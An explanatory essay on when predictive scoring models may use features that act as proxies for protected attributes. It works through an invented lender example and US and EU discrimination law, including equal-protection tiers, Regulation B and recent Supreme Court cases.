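# Which Features a Model May Legitimately Use, and How to Verify It

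## What does it mean for a model to condition on a feature?

Banks, employers, landlords and public agencies use predictive models to score people. A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, a hiring model ranks candidates, and a risk tool in a criminal court estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. Each model uses some facts about a person and leaves out the rest. US law restricts the use of a few traits, including race and sex, which are called protected attributes. It isn't obvious what this restriction requires of a model, because a model's output can correlate with a trait that isn't one of its inputs.

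### Features, targets and training

A feature is a piece of information about a case that a model receives or can compute from what it receives, such as an applicant's income or debt-to-income ratio. The target is the outcome that the model's builder wants to predict and does not yet know, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, denotes the features by X and the target by Y, and defines the model as a function that predicts Y from X.

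Most scoring models make the guess in two steps. They compute a risk score, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), which for a lender is the share of applicants with features x who will repay. They then compare the score with a threshold. The best threshold is 1/2 if a bad loan costs the lender as much as turning away a good customer, and 4/5 if it costs four times as much.

Nobody knows the true r, so the builder estimates it by training. A learning algorithm takes records of past loans, each listing the borrower's features and whether they repaid, and adjusts the function until its scores are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. One classic method, least squares, picks the function with the smallest sum of squared errors. Features gain weight by reducing the error, whether they cause repayment or merely accompany it. Swisher (2026) points out in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*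 that no human designs the categories a model produces. A credit model sorts people by payment history, debt-to-income ratio and dozens of other variables, and the resulting groups may still line up closely with race.

### An invented lender

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom belong to a protected group, G, such as a racial minority. The applicants live in two postal areas, North and South. The lender's model receives each applicant's postal area but not whether they belong to G.

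| | In G | Not in G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| South | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

One applicant in five belongs to G, but the share is one in two in North and about one in fourteen in South. We can therefore infer a good deal about whether an applicant belongs to G from their postal area, but we can't be certain, because half of North's applicants are outside the group and a quarter of the group lives in South.

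Suppose that borrowers from North defaulted more often in the old loan file, and that the trained model refuses everyone in North and approves everyone in South. A real model would be less crude, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple. The lender turns away 150 of the 200 applicants in G, or 75%, and 150 of the 800 others, or just under 19%, even though applicants from North get the same answer whether or not they are in G.

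### Why leaving the attribute out does not settle the matter

Many builders leave protected attributes out of their models. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, traces the habit to American law's preference for colourblind decisions, and gives the example of a loan-default model built without the borrower's race. Computer scientists call this approach fairness through unawareness. It is attractive because anyone with access can check it. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) observes that an inspector can detect direct use of a protected attribute by reading the code or by experiment.

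Other features in the data can reveal the attribute. Sometimes one feature is enough, such as the first name on a résumé, an example in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). More often, many weakly correlated features reveal it together. The textbook's example is a visit to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the textbook was written. One visit is almost no evidence of whether a person is female, but the many such correlations in a whole browsing history combine into stronger evidence.

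Features that are each weakly related to group membership can together predict it accurately. Take two groups of equal size and a feature that follows a bell curve in each, with the averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best possible guess at a person's group from that feature alone is right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With n independent features of the same strength, the accuracy is Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A hundred features give 84%, and four hundred give 98%. Real features are correlated with one another, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice, but commercial data files also contain a great many features.

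Deleting a column can therefore change very little. If a model used the protected attribute and the builder removes it and retrains, the new model can use what the textbook calls a redundant encoding, a combination of the other features that carries the same information. In a large feature space, the new model may be essentially the same function as the first.

Removing the obvious stand-ins as well does not reliably solve this problem. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023) tested this on Adult, a common data set from the 1994 US census, usually used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers removed the sensitive features and then the features highly correlated with them, and trained a separate classifier to predict group membership from the remaining features. The classifier still predicted group membership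 well, and the removals made the income predictions less accurate.

A simulation in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, shows how removing group membership from a model's inputs can affect its predictions. It generates 5,000 artificial people in two groups of about equal size. The outcome depends on a person's underlying ability to repay and, modestly, on their group. A third variable, similar to a ZIP code, is correlated with both. A model given all three variables produces average predictions that differ by 0.105 between the groups. A model given only the ZIP-like variable produces a wider gap of 0.147. The text attributes the increase to heavier reliance on the proxy in place of the missing group variable, but this model also lacks the ability variable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing group membership. The simulation's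 equations imply that removing only the group variable would reduce the gap to roughly 0.04.

### Information, encoding and reliance

"The model knows their race" is a common way to describe such results, and it runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the inputs carry information about the protected attribute. This is a fact about the data, whether or not anyone trains a model. The lender's table is enough to establish it, because 20% of all applicants belong to G, compared with 50% of applicants who live in North.

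A further claim is that the model encodes the attribute, which broadly means that someone could recover the attribute from the model's inputs or internal states. A simple formula has little to examine besides its inputs. A neural network computes layers of intermediate values before it produces an output, so an analyst can also test whether those values still contain information about membership of G. The network may have discarded that information along the way, but the values can never contain more of it than the inputs did, because the network computes them from the inputs.

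A model relies on a feature, or conditions on it, when its output changes because of the feature. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity, which is how well someone could recreate a protected attribute from a feature or set of features, from proxy use. For example, a modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from face images with good accuracy, but a face recognition system built on those images does not necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. In a linear model, the coefficient on the feature indicates use, while in a more complex model someone has to intervene on the feature and see what happens to the prediction.

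Three versions of the lender's model show the difference between having information about G and relying on it. The first refuses everyone in North, so it relies on the postal area. The second receives the postal area but multiplies it by zero, so its inputs carry just as much information about G, but none of it affects the output. The third is a small neural network that copies the postal area into an intermediate value that no later step uses. An analyst could recover membership of G from that value exactly as well as from the table, but would be wrong to conclude that the network's decisions depended on it.

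The opposite mistake is also possible. A lender can point to the missing G column to show that its model does not receive the attribute, but this does not show whether the model relies on features that reveal it.

Even for the model that refuses everyone in North, the claim that it relies on G is contestable. Its decision flips when an applicant's address changes, but not when only their membership of G changes. This shows that the model relies on address, which has proxy capacity for G. Accounts of proxies disagree about what more is needed for this to count as acting on G itself, and a good deal of law depends on the answer.

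### Which law binds whom

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than others, and some statutes make it unlawful unless the decision-maker can justify the practice. The refusal of North could fall under either. If the lender chose the postal area because members of G live there, this is a form of redlining, the old practice of denying services to neighbourhoods because of their racial make-up, and it is disparate treatment through a proxy. If the area was given weight in training because it predicted default, most US scholars, as Weerts and colleagues report, would see no disparate treatment, since nobody selected the variable to disadvantage the group. That would leave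 a disparate impact claim, where the law allows one.

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution binds governments, so whether it applies to a model depends on who runs the model. It covers a county court that uses a risk score or a state agency that screens benefit claims, and courts apply stricter tests under it to distinctions by race or sex than to most others. It does not reach what the Supreme Court called "merely private conduct, however discriminatory or wrongful" (quoted in the Government Publishing Office's *Fourteenth Amendment*, 2022, a chapter of the annotated Constitution). A private firm comes under the clause only where its conduct counts as the state's, and the Court has defined that category more broadly in some periods than in others. Anyone who sues under the clause must prove a discriminatory purpose, not just unequal effects.

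Statutes govern private decision-makers instead. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers, and the Fair Housing Act covers those who sell or rent homes. The lender falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids creditors to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, sex, marital status and age. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under Title VII and the Fair Housing Act but has never ruled on whether ECOA allows them.

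That gap has become important for lenders. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised an "effects test" because committee reports showed that Congress had wanted one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is now in charge of the regulation, reversed that position in its April 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The agency argues that ECOA, unlike the employment and housing statutes, contains no language about the effects of a practice, and that committee reports cannot supply it. Opponents replied that the text, the legislative history and decades of agency practice all support an effects test. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a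 press release from one of the groups representing them.

The new rule leaves two restrictions that matter for the example. First, a credit-scoring system may not use any protected attribute as a variable except age, and it may use age only if it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Second, a neutral criterion remains unlawful if the creditor designed or applied it as a proxy with the intention of helping or harming people because of a protected attribute. So on the CFPB's reading, the 75% refusal rate in G does not by itself put the lender in breach, but the lender's reason for including the postal area in the model might.

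The lender therefore has two tasks, and skill at one doesn't help with the other. It must decide whether its model may use the postal area, which requires legal and moral argument about aims, groups and reasons. It must also verify what the model does use, which requires measurement. Filling in the table above requires knowing who belongs to G, but the model must not have that information. Regulation B also restricts a creditor's freedom to collect or use it, with an exception for lenders that are testing themselves.

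## When does equal-protection law allow a distinction?

The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, not private firms, so suppose a state agency runs the invented lender's loan programme with the same model and applicants. Each refusal is then a government act, and the rejected applicant can challenge it in court as unconstitutional. Courts hold the federal government to the same standard through the Fifth Amendment, so several leading cases concern acts of Congress.

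### The steps of the test

A court first identifies the distinction, meaning who receives a benefit or bears a burden that others do not. Recording a trait does not by itself draw a distinction. For example, the government can report race and sex in census data without equal-protection review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Equal Protection Analysis* (2026), a short guide for Congress. The agency's model does draw a distinction, because it refuses 300 people and approves 700.

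The next step is to identify the trait on which the distinction is based, since that trait determines how strong a justification the court will demand. Here the trait is the postal area, not membership of G.

A justification consists of an aim and a fit. The agency's aim is to avoid lending money that it won't get back. Fit is how closely the distinction tracks that aim. It is imperfect if the model refuses people in North who would have repaid or approves people in South who will default. Almost any rule that sorts people by a general characteristic makes both kinds of mistake, so a court has to decide how many it will tolerate.

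The Supreme Court summarised its three levels of review in Clark v. Jeter (1988), an opinion in CALI's casebook chapter *Nonracial Classifications and Equal Protection*. The last two rows of this table come from later cases.

| | Rational-basis review | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Most traits, including age, income and disability | Sex, birth to unmarried parents | Race, national origin |
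| Aim | Legitimate | Important | Compelling |
| Fit | Rationally related | Substantially related | Narrowly tailored |
| Who must persuade the court | The challenger | The government | The government |
| Which reasons count | Any conceivable reason | The actual reason | The actual reason |

In City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center (1985), the Court explained why it singles out a few traits. Race and national origin are so rarely relevant to a proper aim that a law based on them probably reflects prejudice. Laws that treat the sexes differently often reflect outdated ideas about what men and women can do. The Court had declined to add age to the list in Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia (1976). It reasoned that older people had not suffered a comparable history of deliberate unequal treatment, and that everyone who lives long enough reaches old age.

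### Any conceivable reason

Under rational-basis review, the government nearly always wins. The modern statement of the test comes from the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993), a dispute about satellite dishes on apartment buildings. Congress required cable operators to obtain a local franchise but exempted systems that served only buildings under common ownership or management and did not use a public right-of-way. An operator who ran a wire from one building to the next therefore needed a franchise if the buildings had different owners, but not if they had the same one. Operators who did not qualify for the exemption sued.

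When the court of appeals asked for a justification for the distinction, the Federal Communications Commission replied that it was "unaware of any desirable policy or other considerations" beyond those that one of the judges had already suggested. The court struck the rule down, but the Supreme Court reversed and set out possible reasons for the rule. Tenants who share a landlord can bargain through that landlord, so they may need less protection from the operator. Where the buildings have different owners, the first operator to install a dish can wire up the neighbouring buildings cheaply, undercut any later rival and end up with a monopoly.

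Nobody had to show that Congress had thought of either reason, or that either was true. A challenger must rule out every conceivable basis for the law. The legislature's real motive is irrelevant, and its choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The Court defended this leniency by saying that judges should leave policy to legislatures, particularly when the law has to draw a line somewhere. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the test, as the majority worded it, was "tantamount to no review at all", because he found it hard to imagine a law that no conceivable facts could support.

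Courts also accept a loose fit between a rule and its purpose. Railway Express Agency v. New York (1949), also in CALI's chapter, concerned a city rule that stopped truck owners from selling advertising space on their vehicles but let them advertise their own businesses. The same poster would distract other drivers no matter who owned the truck. The Court accepted that the city might have seen some difference, and held that the city did not have to address every distraction at once. In Murgia, Massachusetts made its uniformed state police retire at 50. The Court upheld the rule while acknowledging that testing each officer's fitness might have been better.

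A court applying these standards would very probably uphold the refusal of North. The agency has a legitimate interest in repayment, and borrowers from North defaulted more often in the old loan file. The court would not ask whether the postal area was the best available predictor, or whether the pattern in the file still held. The agency might not need the file at all, because its lawyers could suggest that jobs in North were less secure. The challenger would then have to show that nobody could rationally believe this.

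### Cases that the government lost

The government sometimes loses under the lenient test. In 1971 Congress denied food stamps to any household with a member unrelated to the rest. Jacinta Moreno, a 56-year-old diabetic with an income of $75 a month, shared a home with another woman and that woman's three children. The rule made Moreno ineligible, and the others would also lose their food stamps if she stayed. In United States Department of Agriculture v. Moreno (1973), the Court found that family ties had nothing to do with the programme's stated purposes, which concerned nutrition and farm surpluses. The few records of the debate suggested that Congress wanted to exclude "hippies", and the Court held that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group is not a legitimate aim.

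The government then argued that the rule prevented fraud. The Court accepted this as a conceivable reason but looked at how the rule worked. Other provisions already dealt with fraud, and people who could afford to change their living arrangements could stay eligible, so the rule mainly excluded people too poor to do so. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, accepted that the rule was imprecise but thought the choice belonged to Congress.

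In Cleburne, a Texas city required a special permit for a group home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities, then refused to grant it. The city required no such permit for apartment buildings, fraternity houses, hospitals or nursing homes. It cited crowding, traffic, fire hazards, a flood plain and the fears of neighbours. The Court considered whether the city's practical concerns applied equally to the uses it freely allowed. A nursing home on the same plot would stand on the same flood plain, and the trial court had found that the city would have permitted an identical home with different residents. The Court concluded that the refusal rested on irrational prejudice. Its reasoning resembles a paired-input test, in which an analyst runs a model on two inputs that differ only in chosen features and compares the outputs.

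In Romer v. Evans (1996), the Court struck down an amendment to Colorado's constitution that barred state and local governments from protecting gay, lesbian and bisexual people against discrimination. Colorado said it wanted to respect landlords' and employers' freedom of association, and to save resources for fighting other discrimination. The Court found the amendment far too broad for either aim, and inferred that hostility explained it. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that a rational basis obviously existed, because only ten years earlier the Court had let states make homosexual conduct a crime.

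These decisions are hard to reconcile with Beach, under which preventing fraud or avoiding floods should have been enough. Justice Marshall argued in Cleburne that the majority was applying a stricter test than it admitted. The decisions can also be read more narrowly, since in each case the government had singled out an unpopular group for reasons that either applied equally to people it left alone or did not come close to explaining what it had done. A challenger would have trouble fitting the refusal of North into this pattern, because borrowers there did default more often in the file, which gives the agency a reason that does not apply equally to South.

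### Actual reasons for distinctions by sex and race

The government may distinguish by sex only if it shows that the distinction is substantially related to an important aim. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma failed to meet this standard for a law that set different minimum ages for men and women to buy beer. The Supreme Court also restricts which aims the government may cite. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the state defended the male-only admissions policy of the Virginia Military Institute (VMI), a public college. In the two years before the lawsuit, 347 women had sent inquiries to VMI, and it had answered none of them.

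Virginia argued that a men's college added variety to its system of higher education. Nobody disputed that some students benefit from single-sex education, or that variety among colleges can serve the public. Under rational-basis review, that would probably have been enough for the state to win. But the Court required a justification that was "genuine, not hypothesized or invented post hoc in response to litigation", and it examined the historical record to see whether Virginia had ever pursued a policy of offering such variety.

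The record did not support Virginia's claim that it kept VMI all-male to preserve variety among its colleges. When the state established VMI in 1839, many people considered higher education dangerous for women, and VMI excluded them as other colleges did. All of Virginia's other public colleges had become coeducational by the mid-1970s, which does not fit a policy of preserving variety. A VMI committee had recommended keeping women out in 1986, but its report focused on the difficulty of attracting them and barely explained its conclusion. Even if Virginia had such a policy, it offered men a unique opportunity without offering women anything comparable.

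Virginia also argued that admitting women would destroy VMI's harsh method of training, but excluding all women was a poor fit for preserving it. The state's experts described what men and women typically need, but both sides agreed that some women could meet the physical standards VMI set for men. The Court would not let the state exclude those women based on a generalisation about other women.

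The government must give its actual reasons for distinctions by race too. In Shaw v. Hunt (1996), the Court held that a state defending a race-based voting district must show that the aim it cites in court was the legislature's actual purpose. Even a sincere aim may not be enough. Harvard and the University of North Carolina openly considered applicants' race to admit diverse classes, and the Court ruled against both in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023). (Harvard is private, but it accepted federal money, and the Court applies the constitutional standard to the statute that governs recipients.) The Court found goals such as training future leaders too vague for a judge to measure. It also found the racial categories crude, since "Asian" covered both East and South Asians. The Court added that because places were limited, an advantage for some applicants was a disadvantage for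 others, and that neither university had said when it would stop considering race.

The decision still allows a university to consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life, if it treats the account as evidence of something about the individual, such as courage or determination. But Chief Justice Roberts warned universities against using essays to recreate the system the Court had just ruled unlawful.

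The lenient and strict tests call for different records. Under rational-basis review, the lenient test, a lawyer can offer a justification devised after the lawsuit began, even if the agency never had it in mind. Under heightened scrutiny, the strict test, the agency must show its actual reason for drawing the distinction. Useful evidence would include design documents, emails and notes on which variables the builders considered and rejected. Experiments on the finished model may show what it does, but they cannot alone show why the agency adopted it.

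### Neutral rules with unequal effects

None of this yet brings the agency's model under strict scrutiny, even if G is a racial group, because the model sorts people by postal area. Washington v. Davis (1976) concerned a neutral rule that affected racial groups unequally. The District of Columbia police department gave recruits a verbal ability test that Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that an unequal effect is relevant evidence but does not by itself trigger strict scrutiny. The challengers had to prove a discriminatory purpose. The Court feared that without this requirement, a great many tax, welfare and licensing laws would be open to attack, since they often burden poorer groups more.

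People seldom announce a discriminatory purpose, so a year later the Court described how to look for one. Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation (1977) concerned a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for affordable housing. Only 27 of its 64,000 residents were Black. The Court told judges to consider how unequal the effect was, the historical background, the events leading up to the decision, any departure from normal procedures or priorities, and what the decision-makers said at the time. It found too little evidence of a discriminatory purpose, because the village had followed its usual procedures and a long-standing zoning policy. The Court added that if challengers prove race was one motive among several, the government can still avoid liability by showing that it would have made the same decision without that motive.

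Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979) settled what counts as a discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute priority for many civil-service jobs. Helen Feeney earned the second-highest score on one examination but ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators must have known the preference would disadvantage women. The Court held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than this knowledge. The legislature has to have chosen the rule at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it. The Court also noted that the preference disadvantaged many men who were not veterans.

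This reasoning becomes strained when a neutral criterion is very close to race. In Hernandez v. New York (1991), a prosecutor removed two bilingual jurors because he doubted that they would accept the official interpreter's version of testimony in Spanish. The defendant argued that this amounted to removing Latinos. Justice Kennedy, writing for four Justices, accepted the prosecutor's explanation because it was based on how the two people had answered questions, and a juror of any background might have answered the same way. He added that a policy of removing everyone who spoke Spanish would be a very different case, and suggested that courts might have to treat a language as a surrogate for race for some groups and in some places.

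We can apply these cases to two versions of the agency. In the first, analysts keep the postal area because it reduces errors on the old loan file, knowing that this will hurt applicants in G. Under Feeney, they act in spite of the effect, so the lenient test applies. In the second, an official tells the analysts to include the postal area because he wants fewer loans to go to G. That purpose is discriminatory, so strict scrutiny applies unless the agency can show that it would have included the area anyway. The model and its decisions are identical in both versions, so no one can tell the two apart by testing the model.

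### Separating race from other motives

Lawful motives can be hard to separate from race when both would lead to the same decision. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court dealt with this problem in the drawing of voting districts. A federal judge had found that Louisiana's congressional map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act because it lacked an additional majority-Black district. The state then drew a map that included one and was also shaped to protect an incumbent. Opponents challenged the new map as racial discrimination.

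In Callais, the Court struck down Louisiana's new district by six votes to three. Politics had influenced the district's shape, but strict scrutiny applied because the state had deliberately set out to make more than half of its voting-age population Black. Students for Fair Admissions had recognised only two aims as compelling enough to justify a distinction by race: preventing imminent danger in prisons, and remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law. Callais added a third, compliance with section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, but read that section as imposing liability only where the evidence strongly suggests intentional discrimination. On that reading, section 2 did not require the extra district, so Louisiana had no compelling reason to create it.

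The Court also changed what challengers must prove under section 2. Earlier plaintiffs had shown that Black and white voters in Louisiana consistently supported different candidates. Voters could split this way because of race, or because of party preference, which correlates with race. The Court now requires an analysis that controls for party. Plaintiffs who propose an alternative map must draw it without using race and meet all of the state's legitimate goals, including political ones. The Court reasoned that modern computers make such a map easy to find if one exists.

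This approach prevents a partisan dispute from passing as a racial one, but it can miss discrimination. A legislature that used party as a stand-in for race could produce much the same map as one that cared only about party, and an analysis that controlled for party would tend to find no discrimination in either. The more closely race and party are correlated, the harder it is to separate them with any statistical comparison.

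The ruling concerns voting districts, so its effect on other decisions is uncertain. If a court extended the approach to the agency's loans, the gap between refusal rates of 75% and 19% would prove little by itself. The court would ask whether a gap remained among applicants who were equally likely to repay. However, strict scrutiny would apply to the agency more easily than to a legislature drawing districts. Under the older cases, it applied to a district only if race was the predominant motive, whereas in most other settings it applies if race played a part.

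### Must a neutral rule cause an aggregate harm?

Davis established that an unequal effect is not sufficient to prove discrimination. *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), which the Supreme Court agreed to hear on 19 October, raises the question of whether an unequal effect is necessary. The case concerns four selective middle schools in Maryland. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the history. After consultants reviewed its admissions, the school district began to take account of poverty levels at applicants' schools. Asian American students were concentrated in more affluent schools, and their share of places fell. At one school it fell from 45.6% to 31.5%, according to K-12 Dive, which took the figures from the parents' complaint.

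A group of parents sued in 2020. The district soon replaced its admissions process with a lottery, which it called the Pandemic Plan. Students qualify through standardised tests, and those at more affluent schools need higher scores. The parents believe the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. The district calls the plan "a colorblind lottery", and the Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) presents it as a response to COVID-19.

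The lower courts dismissed the case without deciding which account was true. In February 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held that the parents had shown no harm to Asian Americans, because the group's share of admissions was no lower than its share of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether people challenging a neutral admissions policy must show an "aggregate disparate impact" measured against the applicant pool.

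The choice of benchmark can decide a case. Suppose the agency used to approve 700 applicants, of whom 182, or 26%, belonged to G. Officials who want fewer loans to go to G then adopt a neutral criterion, and the number falls to 147, or 21%. Compared with the old rule, 35 fewer members of G receive loans. But G makes up only 20% of applicants, so the officials would win under the Fourth Circuit's approach, even if there were emails showing their intent. The model that refuses everyone in North would clearly fail this test, because only 7% of the applicants it approves belong to G.

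The parents argue that, if the applicant pool is the benchmark, a government can set racial targets, meet them and never have to answer for its motives. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, agrees. Somin is a law professor whose wife represented the challengers in the earlier Virginia case on which the Fourth Circuit relied. He mainly argues that, under Arlington Heights, proof of an unconstitutional motive should require the government to justify itself. This is persuasive where the evidence of motive is strong, because the 35 people in the example lost their loans for a forbidden reason even though their group did well overall. But a better benchmark is hard to choose, because comparing the new results with the old ones treats the old shares as the fair starting point, and nobody has a right to those shares.

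When the Court accepted the case, it was expected to hear arguments within months. A ruling for the parents could revive their lawsuit, but they would still have to prove what the district intended.

### The European alternative

Under European Union law, a challenger can succeed without proving a bad motive. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 forbids a neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice pursues a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". It covers private companies that supply goods and services as well as public bodies. In CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (2015), an electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at an accessible height elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice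 accepted this as a legitimate aim but told the Bulgarian court to check whether the company could have achieved it in a less harmful way, and whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the benefit. If G were an ethnic group, a European lender that refused everyone in North would face the same questions. It would have to explain why it could not assess each applicant's income and payment history instead.

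## Is it enough that a feature predicts the outcome?

The lender's simplest defence of using postal area is that it predicts default. Suppose that 25% of borrowers from North and 10% of borrowers from South defaulted in the old loan file, and that a bad loan costs four times as much as a lost good customer. The lender should then approve only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If new applicants behave like the old ones, those from South have a 90% chance and qualify, while those from North have a 75% chance and don't. Refusing all 300 applicants from North avoids 75 defaults and loses 225 good customers. Those defaults would have cost as much as 300 lost customers, so approving South and refusing North is the best the lender can do if it knows only where people live.

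Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker uses the average of a person's social group to fill gaps in what they know about that person. The decision-maker need not dislike the group. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) gives a simple model in which an employer sees a test score that measures ability with some error. The best estimate of a candidate's ability is γ × (the candidate's score) + (1 − γ) × (the average of the candidate's group), where γ is the reliability of the test, between 0 and 1. If two candidates both score 75 but their groups average 60 and 70, the estimates with γ at 0.8 are 72 and 74. The gap comes entirely from group membership, and it disappears as γ approaches 1. Group averages therefore help most when the decision-maker knows little about the individual.

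### How strong must the link be?

Oklahoma used this kind of reasoning in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Craig v. Boren* (1976). The state let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and defended the difference as a traffic-safety measure. Its best evidence was that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women the same age.

Young men were about 11 times as likely to be arrested. The majority looked instead at the 2% of young men who had been arrested, and called this an "unduly tenuous 'fit'" between being male and driving drunk. Justice Stevens, who agreed, objected to restricting all young men because of what that 2% had done.

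Justice Rehnquist argued in dissent that the majority had picked the wrong number, and that the test should be whether the behaviour is sufficiently more common in one group than in the other. He pointed out that the majority's argument would be even stronger against a ban on sales to everyone aged 18 to 20, since police had arrested only about 1% of that age group.

Rehnquist was right that we can't tell from the 2% alone whether men and women differ. (It also isn't a correlation, although the Court called it one. If the two groups were equal in size, the correlation between being male and being arrested would be about 0.09.) But the majority's number, unlike his, reflects how many people the rule burdens who don't contribute to the problem. The two measures can also rank rules differently. Borrowers from North default only 2.5 times as often as borrowers from South, so the lender's rule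 looks weaker than Oklahoma's on Rehnquist's measure. On the majority's measure it looks much stronger, because 25% of the people it burdens would have defaulted.

The Court also doubted that arrests were a good measure of drunk driving, because it suspected that police arrested reckless young men and escorted young women home. A roadside survey in Oklahoma City had found alcohol in the blood of 14.6% of male drivers under 20 and 11.5% of female drivers, a far smaller gap than the one in arrests. Police bias may not explain all of that discrepancy, since the survey counted very low levels of alcohol and Rehnquist noted that young men drove more miles. None of the figures measured the danger of weak beer specifically, and the law barred young men from buying it but not from drinking it.

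Better data could have answered those criticisms, but one footnote raises a different objection. Studies had found the lowest rates of problem drinking among Jews and Italian Catholics. The Court observed that if statistics alone decided the matter, a state could favour those two groups over all other Americans. A more accurate study would not make such a law more acceptable.

### Averages that are true

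The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its 2,000 female employees to contribute 14.84% more to its pension fund than comparable men, which reduced their take-home pay. Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more. Nobody disputed these statistics, but in City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court held that the policy violated Title VII, the employment statute, which forbids discrimination against "any individual" because of sex. Many women die earlier than the average man, and they would have received nothing in return for their extra contributions. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify someone it does not fit.

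The department argued that it had charged for longevity, not for sex. The Court answered that the department had used only sex to calculate the difference. The department also argued that equal contributions would force men to subsidise women. The Court replied that every group insurance scheme involves subsidies. Healthy employees, for example, subsidise the medical care of sick ones, and few people find that unfair.

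Chief Justice Burger, dissenting on this point in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart*, noted that insurers had used separate tables for men and women since at least 1843, and that no employer can know in advance when a given employee will die. In Phelps's model, this means γ is low, which is when a group average is most useful. The department lost even though its statistical case was about as strong as an employer could hope for.

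The ruling was narrow, and an employer could still set aside equal sums for everyone and let retirees buy whatever pension the open market offered. In Arizona v. Norris, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) went further and held that an employer may not offer women smaller monthly payments than men for the same contributions.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more receptive to accuracy as a justification in State v. Loomis (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after considering his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that the tool used his sex. The court replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. It reasoned that including sex made the scores more accurate, which benefited defendants as well as the courts.

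The Loomis decision is weaker authority than it sounds, because Loomis challenged the score on due-process grounds, not equal-protection grounds. The court therefore never asked whether the state could meet the stricter test for distinctions by sex. It was also unclear how the tool used sex. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, the state said it only compared men with other men, and the company kept its method secret. Finally, the court found no proof that the sentencing judge had relied on sex.

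### People the average does not fit

Manhart depends on the wording of a statute. In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court Justices split over how far the Constitution protects people whom a true generalisation does not fit. The case concerned state laws that limit girls' and women's school teams to students whose sex at birth was female. B.P.J., a transgender girl, had taken puberty blockers and then oestrogen, and had never gone through male puberty. She accepted that males generally have an athletic advantage and that schools may keep separate teams, but argued that the generalisation fails for girls like her. The two sides' experts disagreed about this, and the lower courts had not settled it.

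Six Justices held that she would lose even if she was right about the science. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a court should judge a distinction by sex according to how it relates to the overall problem, not by how well it works in an individual case. The fit may be too loose if the state's reasons do not apply to "an especially large subclass", but otherwise the state need not make exceptions. He feared that judges would end up comparing the muscle mass and lung capacity of individual athletes.

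Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented from this part of the decision. She argued that if a state's reasons for a rule do not apply to an easily identified group, and exempting that group would not jeopardise the state's aim, then refusing the exemption suggests that the state is relying on a stereotype. She did not claim that a rule must fit every individual. She cited Caban v. Mohammed (1979), which concerned a New York law that let unmarried mothers, but not unmarried fathers, block the adoption of their children. The Court ruled for a father who had helped to raise his children, although the state's generalisation about absent fathers might have held for many others. Sotomayor would have sent B.P.J.'s case back for findings of fact, and said that West Virginia might well win.

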